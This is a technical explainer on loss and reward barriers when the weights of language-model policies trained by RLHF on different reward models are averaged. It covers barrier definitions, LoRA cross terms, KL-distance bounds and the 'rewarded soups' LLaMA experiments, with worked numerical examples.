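# Loss barriers between language models fine-tuned on different reward models

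## What is being interpolated, and what counts as a barrier?

A neural network computes its output from a long list of numbers called weights. If two networks share an architecture, averaging the matching entries in their lists gives a third network. When the two networks were trained separately from scratch, the third is usually useless. The error rises along the line between the two sets of weights, and the height of that rise is the loss barrier. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model often have no significant barrier between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. Researchers have used this property to blend language models by training two copies on different rewards and averaging their weights to get a model in between. A barrier would make some of these blends poor, but the usual way of measuring one does not work for copies trained on different rewards.

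### Two policies from one starting point

A chat model is typically trained in three rounds. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, which produces an SFT model that can follow instructions. The third round trains the model to give answers that get a higher score.

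That score comes from a reward model. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a second network on these comparisons to score any answer. The scores depend on who made the comparisons and what they were looking for, so two reward models for the same task can score the same answer differently. For news summaries, one may reward completeness and another faithfulness to the article.

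Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then treats the SFT model as a policy, meaning a map from a prompt to a distribution over answers. The training loop samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With no brake this goes badly. A reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its training data, and enough optimisation turns up odd answers with undeserved high scores. The usual brake is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the score a measure of how far the policy has moved. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

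J(π) = E[ r(x, a) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, a is an answer sampled from π, r is the reward model and π_ref is a reference policy, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(a|x) − log π_ref(a|x) over answers from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The constant β sets the price of moving away.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), which takes this formulation from a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, notes that the best policy has a closed form. It is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by its reward:

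π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp( r(x, a) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula also fixes what a perfect blend would be. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for rewards r₁ and r₂, with the same reference and the same β. Putting the mixed reward (1−μ)r₁ + μr₂ into the formula and taking logarithms gives

log π_μ(a|x) = (1−μ) · log π₁(a|x) + μ · log π₂(a|x) + a constant that depends only on x.

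The ideal policy for a weighted sum of rewards therefore mixes the log-probabilities of the two separate policies in the same proportions. *PoEM* (2026) uses this fact to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning without running it. Averaging weights is a different operation because a network's log-probabilities are not a linear function of its weights, so the algebra above does not guarantee that the averaged network is close to π_μ.

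### Averaging the weights

Write θ₁ for the weights of the policy trained on the first reward and θ₂ for those of the policy trained on the second. The mixture is

θ_λ = (1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

with an interpolation coefficient λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 it is the first policy and at λ = 1 the second.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed interpolating the weights of policies trained on different rewards, and calls the result a rewarded soup. Its language experiments start from LLaMA-7b, a 7-billion-weight model, after supervised fine-tuning on instructions. The KL setting is 0.05 for summarisation and 0.2 for the other tasks.

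Like many such experiments, these use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of retraining all the weights. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and learns an addition BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B has 16 columns, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W.

With LoRA, "averaging the weights" is ambiguous. Averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ gives W + (1−λ)B₁A₁ + λB₂A₂, which lies on the straight line between the two full matrices. Averaging the B's and the A's separately and then multiplying gives a matrix that differs from this by λ(1−λ)(B₁−B₂)(A₁−A₂). The difference vanishes at both ends and is largest in the middle, where one would look for a barrier. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolates the updates and then merges them into the base model, which avoids this discrepancy.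 Results are hard to compare when a paper doesn't specify which average it used.

Rewarded soups are attractive because they need fewer training runs than the standard alternative, scalarised training, often called MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning). Scalarised training fixes the proportions first and trains a single policy on (1−μ)R₁ + μR₂, so every new μ needs a new run. Eleven values of μ therefore take eleven runs, while a rewarded soup takes two, and the user can pick λ afterwards by trying mixtures on some sample prompts. One could also keep both policies and combine their predictions token by token, which is closer to the log-probability formula. Rame and colleagues found that this worked better than weight averaging in an image-captioning test, but it doubles the compute needed to produce every answer.

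### The usual definition and its hidden assumption

The standard measure of a barrier comes from experiments where both networks do the same job. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different random orders. They defined the barrier as the highest error anywhere on the line minus the mean error of the two endpoints. With loss in place of error, this is

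max over λ of L(θ_λ) − ½( L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) )

*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) and Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), both give this formula and require that L(θ₁) ≈ L(θ₂). Two runs on the same task with the same data normally meet this condition.

Measuring a barrier as the highest loss on the path minus the mean of the endpoint losses assumes that the endpoints have similar losses. Two policies trained on different rewards normally violate this assumption. Each should do well on its own reward and worse on the other, since otherwise there would be little reason to train both. Suppose a loss rises linearly along the path from 1.0 at the first endpoint to 1.6 at the second. There is no barrier, but the formula gives 0.3, because the highest loss is 1.6 and the mean of the endpoints is 1.3. Whenever the loss changes linearly along the path, the formula gives half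 the gap between the endpoint losses.

The formula can also miss a real bump. Suppose the loss a quarter of the way along is 1.35, where a straight line between the endpoint losses would give 1.15. The highest loss is still the 1.6 at the far end, so the formula still gives 0.3.

The remedy is to compare each mixture with the chord, the straight line between the two endpoint scores, at the same λ:

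max over λ of L(θ_λ) − [ (1−λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂) ]

*Manifold Metric* (2024) takes this version from Entezari and colleagues (2021), and both *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) use it. It agrees with the average-endpoint formula when the endpoints have equal loss, which is probably why both are used with little dispute. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses a more lenient definition, which counts a barrier only where the loss rises above the worse endpoint by some margin.

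For endpoint losses of 1.0 and 1.6, the three definitions give quite different readings of the same path:

| Shape of the path | Above the average endpoint | Above the chord | Above the worse endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bump to 1.35 a quarter of the way along | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Peak of 1.7 at the midpoint | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

### From loss to reward

Reinforcement learning has no obvious "loss" to put into these formulas. The quantity that PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm in the *Rewarded soups* experiments) minimises during training depends on answers sampled from the policy of the moment, so its value for one model means little beside its value for another. What one can compare is the average reward R_k on a fixed set of prompts, with the sign turned round because higher is now better. The reward barrier for reward k is

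max over λ of [ (1−λ)R_k(θ₁) + λR_k(θ₂) ] − R_k(θ_λ)

Linear connectivity in this setting, as Rame and colleagues define it, means that the barrier is zero for every reward at once. For any number of policies with shares λᵢ that add up to one, the condition is

R_k(Σλᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σλᵢ R_k(θᵢ) for every reward k.

They present it as a working hypothesis to test, since no theorem guarantees it for real networks.

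The chord is the expected reward from keeping both policies and sending each prompt to the second with probability λ and to the first otherwise. An interpolated model that falls below the chord on every reward is therefore worse than this simple random choice between the two original models, although the random choice requires storing both models and may give users noticeably different answers from one prompt to the next.

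The size of a reward barrier depends on the reward model's units, which are arbitrary. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) makes a related point about error barriers, that an absolute number does not show how serious the loss of performance is across tasks of different difficulty. Dividing by the gap between the endpoint scores helps, but it does not correct for curvature in the scale. Shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive constant does not change whether a mixture scores above or below the chord, but a nonlinear transformation can, so a claim that a mixture beats the chord should state the scale. For example, suppose that on a single prompt the endpoints have raw scores of 0 and 4 and the midpoint scores 2, exactly on the chord. The logistic function, which is used to convert reward differences into predicted win rates, maps the endpoints to 0.50 and 0.98 and the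 midpoint to 0.88, far above the new chord at 0.74.

### Three ways for a mixture to fail

Suppose that, on R₁, the policy trained on R₁ scores 1.0, the policy trained on R₂ scores 0.2, and the even mixture scores 0.5. The chord is 0.6 at the midpoint, so the mixture is below it by 0.1, an eighth of the gap between the endpoints, and the condition for connectivity fails. Under the worse-endpoint definition there is no barrier, because 0.5 is well above 0.2.

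How much this matters depends on the other reward. Suppose R₂ runs the opposite way, from 0.2 to 1.0, and the even mixture scores 0.7 on it. The mixture then has rewards of (0.5, 0.7), the same average rewards as choosing the second policy at random 62.5% of the time. In this case only the slider's calibration is off, because λ = 0.5 acts like 0.625. If the mixture scores only 0.6 on R₂, it does lose performance, because choosing each policy half the time gives (0.6, 0.6), which is higher on the first reward and equal on R₂.

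Rame and colleagues present their main language-model results as curves of one reward against the other, and take a curve above the straight line between the endpoints as confirmation of their condition. These plots omit λ. A midpoint of (0.5, 0.75) would be above the line but still 0.1 below the chord on R₁. The curve is good evidence that the mixtures are useful compromises, which is what most users care about, but the condition is stricter, and testing it requires plotting each reward against λ.

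A mixture that scores **below both endpoints** is a more serious failure. If R₁ at the midpoint were 0.1, the mixture would do worse on the first reward than a policy that never trained on it. Slider calibration cannot explain that. It suggests that the line has left the region of working models, which is what the word "barrier" brings to mind. Every score below both endpoints is also below the chord, but a score below the chord can still lie between the endpoints.

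A mixture can pass both tests and still score worse than a model from scalarised training. Suppose the endpoints again score (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0), and the even mixture scores (0.65, 0.65), which is above the chord on both rewards. If a single run on the average of the two rewards reaches (0.8, 0.8), the mixture saves compute but scores 0.15 lower on each reward. A search for barriers along the line would not reveal this shortfall, because there is no barrier.

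*Diffract* (2026) contains an example of this, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from continued pretraining and involves no rewards. The experiments further train copies of one pretrained model on different domains, such as mathematics and general text, then interpolate between them. When the shared model had seen only 20 billion tokens, the interpolated models fell below the chord. At 400 billion tokens they were roughly on it, and at 4 trillion they were above it, slightly for a model with 1 billion weights and clearly for one with 7 billion. Across those token budgets and model sizes, however, training directly on a mixture of the data did better than interpolation.

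A comparison with scalarised training is only fair if everything else is the same. The ideal reference would be the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other available model improves one reward without lowering another. Nobody knows the true front for a real task, because a better algorithm or better data could always push it outwards. Rame and colleagues therefore define the front relative to a training procedure, and compare soups with scalarised runs that use the same starting point and settings.

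### What a sound measurement needs

The λ grid has to be fine enough to catch a dip. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values, Kiss and colleagues used 25, and the efficiency comparison in *Rewarded soups* uses 11. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses five, including the endpoints, to interpolate between a language model tuned by reinforcement learning and one tuned by evolution strategies (a method that tries random changes to the weights and keeps what helps). It reports no significant barrier, but its grid could miss a dip narrower than a quarter of the line. Testing only the midpoint may well miss the worst point when the endpoints are unequal. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* notes that barriers typically peak at the midpoint, but that observation comes from networks with similar endpoints.

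Each reward needs its own curve. In the example with rewards of (0.5, 0.7), the average of the two is 0.6 at the midpoint and at both ends, so a plot of the average is flat and doesn't show the shortfall on R₁.

Reward models are imperfect proxies, and two of them can overrate the same kind of bad answer, so the measurement also needs a quality measure from outside them, such as human judgements, accuracy on a task with known answers, or the loss on ordinary text. The outside measure can also mislead. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* measured the loss on the correct final answer to maths problems, placed directly after the prompt, and reports a sharp barrier on one line, beyond the midpoint, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64. One end of that line is a model tuned with DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate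 reward model). It writes much longer solutions, with a median of 5,100 characters against 1,100 in one comparison. A model tuned to write long solutions gives low probability to an answer without working, so its loss is high even when it can solve the problem. The paper acknowledges this distortion but maintains that interpolation still destroys the solution. The chord also matters here, because the loss has to rise along any path that ends at a high-loss model.

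Experimenters should also record the KL from the SFT model at every λ. In RLHF, reward gains come partly from moving away from the SFT model, so a mixture that has moved less may score lower for that reason alone. Mixtures are likely to have moved less. For example, if the two policies have moved equally far from the SFT model in perpendicular directions, their midpoint is only 71% as far from it in weight space. A low reward there could indicate a barrier or a policy that resembles an earlier stage of training. Comparing the mixture with a checkpoint from one of the original runs at the same KL would help distinguish these cases. The plot should also include the SFT model's own scores, since a mixture that does not beat the SFT model on either reward has no use, wherever it falls relative to the chord.

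Finally, noise can hide a dip. Suppose that scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two endpoints and the midpoint each get an independent sample of n prompts. The estimated distance from the chord then has a standard error of about 1.22/√n. With 100 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.12, which is too large to detect the 0.1 dip in the example. With 2,500, it is 0.024, and the dip is easy to detect. Using the same prompts for all three models usually reduces the error further, because hard prompts lower all three scores together.

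Taking the maximum over a grid biases the barrier estimate upward. On a perfectly straight path, the largest of nine independent errors averages about one and a half standard errors above zero, so a path with no barrier will appear to have a small one. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* describes the usual convention of calling two networks connected if the barrier is below the expected noise of the loss estimate. Frankle and colleagues set the threshold at 2 percentage points of error. Picking the best-scoring mixture inflates its score in the same way. Kiss and colleagues concede that choosing λ on the test set is data contamination. Choosing λ on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another avoids this.

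More prompts cannot make up for having only one pair of training runs. Reinforcement learning gives somewhat different policies from different random seeds, so it is reasonable to follow Frankle and colleagues in averaging over nine combinations of starting weights and data order, though this takes a lot of compute for language models. A useful control is to interpolate between two runs on the *same* reward with different seeds. If that line dips as much as the line between runs on different rewards, the difference in reward did not cause the barrier.

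## Why would models fine-tuned from one starting point be linearly connected?

The first good evidence that a shared start removes barriers came from image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues wanted to know how early in training a network's outcome becomes fixed. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and image distortions. They then measured the error along the line between the two trained networks, and repeated this for many values of k.

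At k = 0 the copies share only their random initial weights. In LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, the error rose by less than a percentage point along the line between them. In every other network it rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier shrank as k grew, and then vanished. This took 2,000 steps of shared training in ResNet-20, a small image classifier (about 3% of the total), 1,000 steps in VGG-16 (1.5%), and about 20% of training in the larger ResNet-50.

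A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training each copy for the full number of steps after the split, no matter when the split happened, and restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so in these two networks, at least, the result depended on the state of the network at the split.

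In fine-tuning, the shared part of training is usually much longer than the separate part. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on four other datasets, one each of photographs, clip art, doodles and chest X-rays. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the same data from random weights. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some mixtures of the two did slightly better than either network. There was a clear barrier between two networks trained from scratch, and it was only slightly smaller when both started from the same random weights.

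The photographs, clip art and doodles share 345 object classes, so a network fine-tuned on one dataset can classify images from another. In an experiment closer to the case of two rewards, Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between networks fine-tuned on different datasets, for example doodles and clip art, and tested the mixtures on photographs. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line. But these networks all learn to give the same names to the same objects, whereas two reward models can disagree about which answer is better.

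Neyshabur and colleagues describe their fine-tuned networks as lying in one *basin*, a convex region (one that contains the whole line between any two of its points) where the loss is almost constant, with higher loss just outside. This description can't apply unchanged to policies trained on different rewards, because two such policies normally score quite differently on each reward. At most, the score might change smoothly along the line from one policy to the other, without a dip.

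### What a trained start fixes

Networks trained from scratch do not average well, partly because their hidden units have no fixed order. For example, one network might have a layer with two units, where the first detects edges and the second detects colour. Another network could have the same detectors in the opposite order, with the next layer's weights rearranged to match, and its outputs would be identical. Averaging the two networks' weights gives two identical units, each half an edge detector and half a colour detector, so the next layer can no longer separate edges from colour.

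Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that much of the barrier can come from mismatches like this. Transformers allow other rearrangements besides reordering, such as rotating the vector that passes from layer to layer and adjusting the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stay the same. Theus and colleagues searched for rearrangements that align one independently trained network with another. After alignment, they found low or zero barriers, measured against the chord, between GPT-2 language models and between image transformers. Connectivity therefore doesn't require a shared start, but a shared start provides matching units without a search.

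The runs from identical random weights show that starting with units in the same order is not enough by itself to keep two models linearly connected. This is plausibly because random units have no roles yet, so noise early in training can give the same role to different units in the two copies. After enough shared training, the roles are mostly settled. If this is right, an SFT model should be a fairly safe starting point for separate fine-tuning runs, because it has already been through all of pretraining.

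Networks that start from pretrained weights also tend to stay closer together. In the clip-art experiment, two fine-tuned networks ended 178 units apart in weight space, against 822 for two networks trained from scratch. In the X-ray experiment, the distances were similar, at 200 for the fine-tuned pair and 255 for the pair trained from scratch, yet the pair trained from scratch still had a barrier. Distance alone therefore does not determine whether two networks connect, which is a reason for caution about the theory below, since it relies mostly on distance.

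For fine-tuned models, the arithmetic of gradient steps gives another explanation. Let both policies take a single step of size s from the shared start θ₀, each along the gradient of its own reward, g₁ or g₂. Their mixture is

θ_λ = θ₀ + s · [ (1−λ)g₁ + λg₂ ]

which is exactly where one step on the reward (1−λ)R₁ + λR₂ would lead. After one plain gradient step, then, a rewarded soup and scalarised training give the same model. They separate later because each run computes its next gradient at a different point. Crisostomi develops this view for supervised fine-tuning, treating the difference between a fine-tuned model and its start as an approximate gradient.

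Reinforcement learning may stay near this one-step picture for longer than expected. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model. During a run, most weights and most token log-probabilities changed roughly in proportion to the number of steps, with an R² above 0.7 for a straight-line fit. This suggests that the direction of training changes slowly. But the result describes individual runs, and two runs that each follow a straight path from the same start can still end far apart.

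There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning here. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the weight changes of different RLVR models, unlike those of supervised models, did not share main directions. It is therefore risky to assume that two policies trained with reinforcement learning will be linearly connected because two supervised fine-tunes were.

### Quadratic rewards

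Rame and colleagues prove some results for a simplified case. They treat each reward, as a function of the weights, as a quadratic hill with its peak at the policy trained on that reward. This amounts to a second-order Taylor approximation, which is reasonable if all the weights in question are close together. In the simplest version the hills are perfectly round:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − c_i · ‖θ − θ_i‖²

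Here c_i is the curvature, which sets how quickly the reward falls away from the peak. Under this assumption, their Lemma 2 proves that the best model for the mixed reward (1−μ)R₁ + μR₂ lies on the line between the two policies. Setting the gradient of the mixed reward to zero gives its position:

λ = μc₂ / ( (1−μ)c₁ + μc₂ )

If the curvatures are equal, the best λ equals μ. If the second reward has three times the curvature of the first and the two have equal weight, the best λ is 0.75, because moving away from the second peak lowers the reward more than moving the same distance from the first.

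Real rewards are unlikely to have the same curvature in every direction. Changing a given weight may affect completeness a great deal and faithfulness hardly at all. Lemma 3 therefore lets each weight have its own pair of curvatures, one for each reward. The best model then needs a different λ for each weight, given by the same formula with that weight's curvatures, but a rewarded soup uses one λ for all of them. The reward lost by using a single λ is proportional to a weighted variance of the individual best λ's.

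The bound depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures over all the weights. Write Δ₁ for the first policy's advantage on its own reward, R₁(θ₁) − R₁(θ₂), and Δ₂ for the second policy's advantage on R₂. When both equal Δ, the bound is

shortfall ≤ Δ · μ²(1−μ)²(M−1)² / ( μ(1−μ)(M−1)² + M )

When μ = ½, Δ = 1 and M = 2, every individual best λ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Their weighted mean is ½, so none is more than 1/6 from the mean, and their variance is at most 1/36, or about 0.03. Increasing M to 10 widens the range to between 1/11 and 10/11 and raises the bound on the variance to about 0.17.

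A model with only two weights can reach this bound. Suppose R₁ is ten times as sensitive to the first weight as R₂ is, and R₂ is ten times as sensitive to the second weight as R₁ is. The even mixture sets both weights halfway between the two policies' values and scores 0.75 on each reward. The best compromise keeps the first weight close to the first policy's value and the second close to the second policy's, and scores 0.92 on each.

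As M grows, the bound approaches 0.25, which is uninformative because the even mixture already scores 0.75 and no model can score above 1. M is the worst ratio among all the weights, so it could easily be large in a real network. Rame and colleagues expect it to be larger when the rewards conflict. The actual shortfall may be much smaller than the bound if the extreme ratios belong to weights that barely differ between the two policies.

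However, these lemmas cannot predict a barrier, because a quadratic hill is concave and a concave function never falls below its chord. Rame and colleagues plot the soup's reward against the chord for this case and conclude that the result validates their connectivity hypothesis, but no choice of curvatures could have put the soup below the chord. Lemma 3 does bound the soup's shortfall from the best possible model, which a comparison with scalarised training might reveal.

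The quadratic assumption can be checked against data. It implies that the mixture's score on the first reward is R₁(θ₁) − λ²Δ₁, so the even mixture keeps three quarters of the first policy's advantage. Rame and colleagues plotted scores along the line for image captioning, using two measures of word overlap with human captions as rewards. ROUGE followed a quadratic curve, but BLEU1 changed linearly.

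We would expect a roughly linear curve if the policy stopped well short of the reward's peak. RLHF policies stop short by design, since the KL penalty trades some reward for staying near the SFT model. The reward may still be concave in that region, in which case the chord condition holds. But Lemmas 2 and 3 assume that each policy is at the peak of its own reward.

### From averaged weights to averaged predictions

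Lemma 4 approaches the question through the network's outputs. Let f(θ) be the output for some fixed input. If the two policies are close, a first-order expansion around the mixture gives

f(θ₁) ≈ f(θ_λ) + λ · ∇f(θ_λ) · (θ₁ − θ₂)

f(θ₂) ≈ f(θ_λ) − (1−λ) · ∇f(θ_λ) · (θ₁ − θ₂)

If we multiply the first line by 1−λ and the second by λ, then add them, the gradient terms cancel, and the averaged prediction is approximately f(θ_λ), the prediction of the averaged model. The leading error is ½λ(1−λ) times the curvature of f along the line times the squared distance between the policies, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error.

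The approximation can hold over longer distances than the Taylor expansion guarantees. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared each layer's activations in a mixture of two image classifiers with the average of the two classifiers' activations, at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. When the classifiers were linearly connected, the mixture's activations pointed in almost the same direction as the average in nearly every layer, even though the two classifiers' own activations differed. The match was much worse for networks trained independently and left unaligned.

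Zhou and colleagues trace this partly to ReLU, a function that sets a unit's negative inputs to zero. If a unit's input has the same sign in both networks, applying ReLU to the average input gives the average of the two outputs. Fine-tuned copies of one network probably share most of these signs, which would be another benefit of a shared starting point. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so the argument would hold only approximately for them.

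Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the features average in this way in the output layer and both networks have an error rate of at most ε, the mixture's error rate is at most 2ε. This bound is of little use with two rewards, because the policy trained on the second reward may do badly on the first, and ε must be at least as large as the higher of the two error rates.

Even a perfect average of predictions can fall below the chord. Suppose, as an invented example, that two policies choose between answers A and B, and that one reward gives 1 for A while the other gives 1 for B. The first policy chooses A 88% of the time, a log-odds of 2, and the second almost never chooses A, with a log-odds of −6. If the network's log-odds were exactly linear in its weights, Lemma 4 would hold with no error, and the midpoint would have a log-odds of −2. It would then choose A only 12% of the time, while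 the chord's value there is 44%. But it would choose B the other 88% of the time, so the only error is in how the slider's position maps to the trade-off between the two rewards.

The more serious problem is distance. A hypothetical model with a single weight x and reward exp(−x²/2) illustrates this. The first policy is at the peak, x = 0, and the second is some distance away.

| Distance between policies | Second policy's reward | Midpoint's reward | Chord at the midpoint |
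|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Near the peak, this curve is approximately quadratic, and the midpoint scores above the chord. Beyond x = 1, the curve bends the other way and flattens out, which a quadratic approximation at the peak cannot capture. At distance 2, the midpoint is still above the chord, but the mixture at λ = 0.75 scores 0.32 against a chord of 0.35, so testing only the midpoint would miss the dip. At distance 3, the midpoint is well below the chord. None of these mixtures scores below both endpoints, because the curve has only one peak. A mixture could do so only if the reward had a second high region with a valley in between.

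The illustration generalizes. Let D be the distance between the policies, and suppose the reward's second derivative along the line between them never exceeds κ. Then the mixture can fall below the chord by at most ½λ(1−λ)κD², which is κD²/8 at the midpoint. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect connectivity between fine-tuned models, because it doesn't require the rewards to be quadratic or the policies to be at a peak. However, κ must hold along the whole line, and it can't be determined from the two endpoints alone.

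### The complication with LoRA

The arguments so far assume a straight line in the full weight matrices. With LoRA, averaging the factors B and A separately follows a different path. Multiplying out the averaged factors gives

[ (1−λ)B₁ + λB₂ ] · [ (1−λ)A₁ + λA₂ ] = (1−λ)²B₁A₁ + λ²B₂A₂ + λ(1−λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Subtracting the straight line's (1−λ)B₁A₁ + λB₂A₂ leaves the difference mentioned earlier, a cross term of −λ(1−λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

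At the midpoint, each policy's own update has a weight of a quarter instead of a half, and the cross products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ also have a weight of a quarter each. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the same expansion for any number of adapters in federated learning, where many devices fine-tune copies of a model and a server averages the results. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls the cross products "chimeric" because each pairs a B trained on one device's data with an A trained on another's.

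Starting both runs from the same adapter weights keeps the cross term small. LoRA normally begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If both runs start with the same A and their adapter weights change little, B₁ − B₂ and A₁ − A₂ are both small, and their product is even smaller. If the runs start with different random A matrices, A₁ − A₂ is large from the start.

A hypothetical adapter with one number in each factor shows how much the starting point can matter when factors are averaged. Both runs start from A = 1. The first ends with B = 0.2 and A = 1.1, for an update of 0.22, and the second ends with B = 0.1 and A = 0.9, for an update of 0.09. Averaging the factors gives 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.150, close to the average update of 0.155. If the second run instead starts from A = −1 and ends with B = −0.1 and A = −0.9, its update is still 0.09, so the second policy behaves exactly as before.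 But the averaged factors are now 0.05 and 0.1, and their product is 0.005, so the mixture loses almost everything that both runs learned.

*CFLoRA* (2026) notes that the error may also grow with the number of training steps between averages, as the factors move further apart. Long RLHF runs could therefore have a noticeable cross term even if they share a starting point.

Federated learning needs special methods for this because training has to continue from the averaged adapter. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the factors and adds the missing difference to the frozen weights. Testing for a barrier only requires averaging the products and adding the result to W. One can also keep the mixture as an adapter by placing (1−λ)B₁ and λB₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂, which reproduces the averaged products exactly at twice the rank. If a dip appears with averaged factors but not with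 averaged products, the cross term caused it, not a barrier on the straight line.

### How far the KL penalty limits distance

The KL penalty keeps each policy's outputs near the SFT model's, but it doesn't directly constrain the weights, so it doesn't guarantee connectivity even if closeness in weight space protects against barriers. With LoRA, for example, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged. The policy and its KL from the SFT model stay the same, but the factors are far from where they were. Averaging the original and rescaled factors would give 5.5B × 0.55A, about three times the original update. Training is unlikely to rescale an adapter like this, but the example proves that a small KL doesn't imply a short distance in weight space.

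How far the weights can move for a given KL divergence depends on the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the output distribution responds to a small change in the weights. For a small change δ, the KL is approximately ½δᵀFδ. If the response is at least m in every direction that training uses, a KL of K limits the length of δ to about √(2K/m). With K = 0.01, the limit is 0.14 when m = 1 and 14 when m = 0.0001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves a bound under this kind of condition for a single step of reinforcement learning, but this does not imply that the weights stay close to the start over thousands of steps.

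The weights can move far in directions that barely affect the outputs without creating a barrier, as long as the outputs hardly change anywhere along the line between the two models. A barrier can still arise if a direction that looks flat near the SFT model stops being flat further out, or if two changes that are harmless separately are harmful together.

The KL penalty keeps the two policies close to each other only by keeping each close to the SFT model. Pinsker's inequality implies that if each policy has a KL of at most K from the SFT model, the probabilities they give to any set of answers differ by at most √(2K). This bound is 0.2 for K = 0.02. At K = 0.5 it reaches 1, which is no constraint because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. For 100-token answers, an average KL of only 0.005 per token is enough to reach K = 0.5.

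The KL penalty may have little effect in short runs. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that the penalty may barely influence training while the policy is still close to the reference model, and becomes a real constraint when the policy needs to move further. The runs in *Rewarded soups* lasted only one or two epochs on each language task, with a learning rate of about 0.000014. The low learning rate and short training could have kept those policies close together with or without a KL penalty.

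## What has been found between language models trained on different rewards?

Only a few papers report training language models on different reward models and then averaging their weights. The fullest test is still by Rame and colleagues, who trained LLaMA-7b policies for five writing tasks and found that mixtures of the policies' weights scored well on both rewards. But the settings they used made a barrier fairly unlikely, and later work has mostly tested something slightly different.

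### The LLaMA experiments

Rame and colleagues first trained LoRA adapters on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers. Starting from these adapters, they ran PPO once for each reward model, changing nothing else between runs. They used public reward models from Hugging Face.

| Task | What the two reward models score | Passes over the data | KL setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reuters news | Completeness; faithfulness to the article | 2 | 0.05 |
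| Summaries of Reddit posts | Completeness; faithfulness to the post | 1 | 0.05 |
| Answers to Stack Exchange questions | Adequacy of the answer, for both | 1 | 0.2 |
| Movie reviews | The same pair as for Stack Exchange | 1 | 0.2 |
| Helpful assistant | Adequacy of the answer, for both | 1 | 0.2 |

For each task, they plotted the mixtures' scores on one reward against their scores on the other. The curve was always above the straight line between the two trained policies. It also passed through the scores of a policy trained on the average of the two rewards, so at that point the mixture matched scalarised training.

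Without λ, such plots can't show whether the chord condition holds for each reward, but they make a deep barrier unlikely. In the earlier example, the two policies score (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0). A mixture that scored only 0.1 on the first reward would need more than 1.1 on the second to be above the line between them, which is higher than the second policy scores on the reward it was trained for.

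For the two summarisation tasks, Rame and colleagues trained several scalarised policies with different proportions of the two rewards, which gave a second curve to compare with the soup's. They measured each curve by its hypervolume, here the area between the curve and an ideal point that scores highly on both rewards, so a smaller value is better. In the same example, with an ideal point of (1, 1), the area is 0.32 for the straight line, 0.28 for a curve through (0.65, 0.65) and 0.16 for one through (0.8, 0.8).

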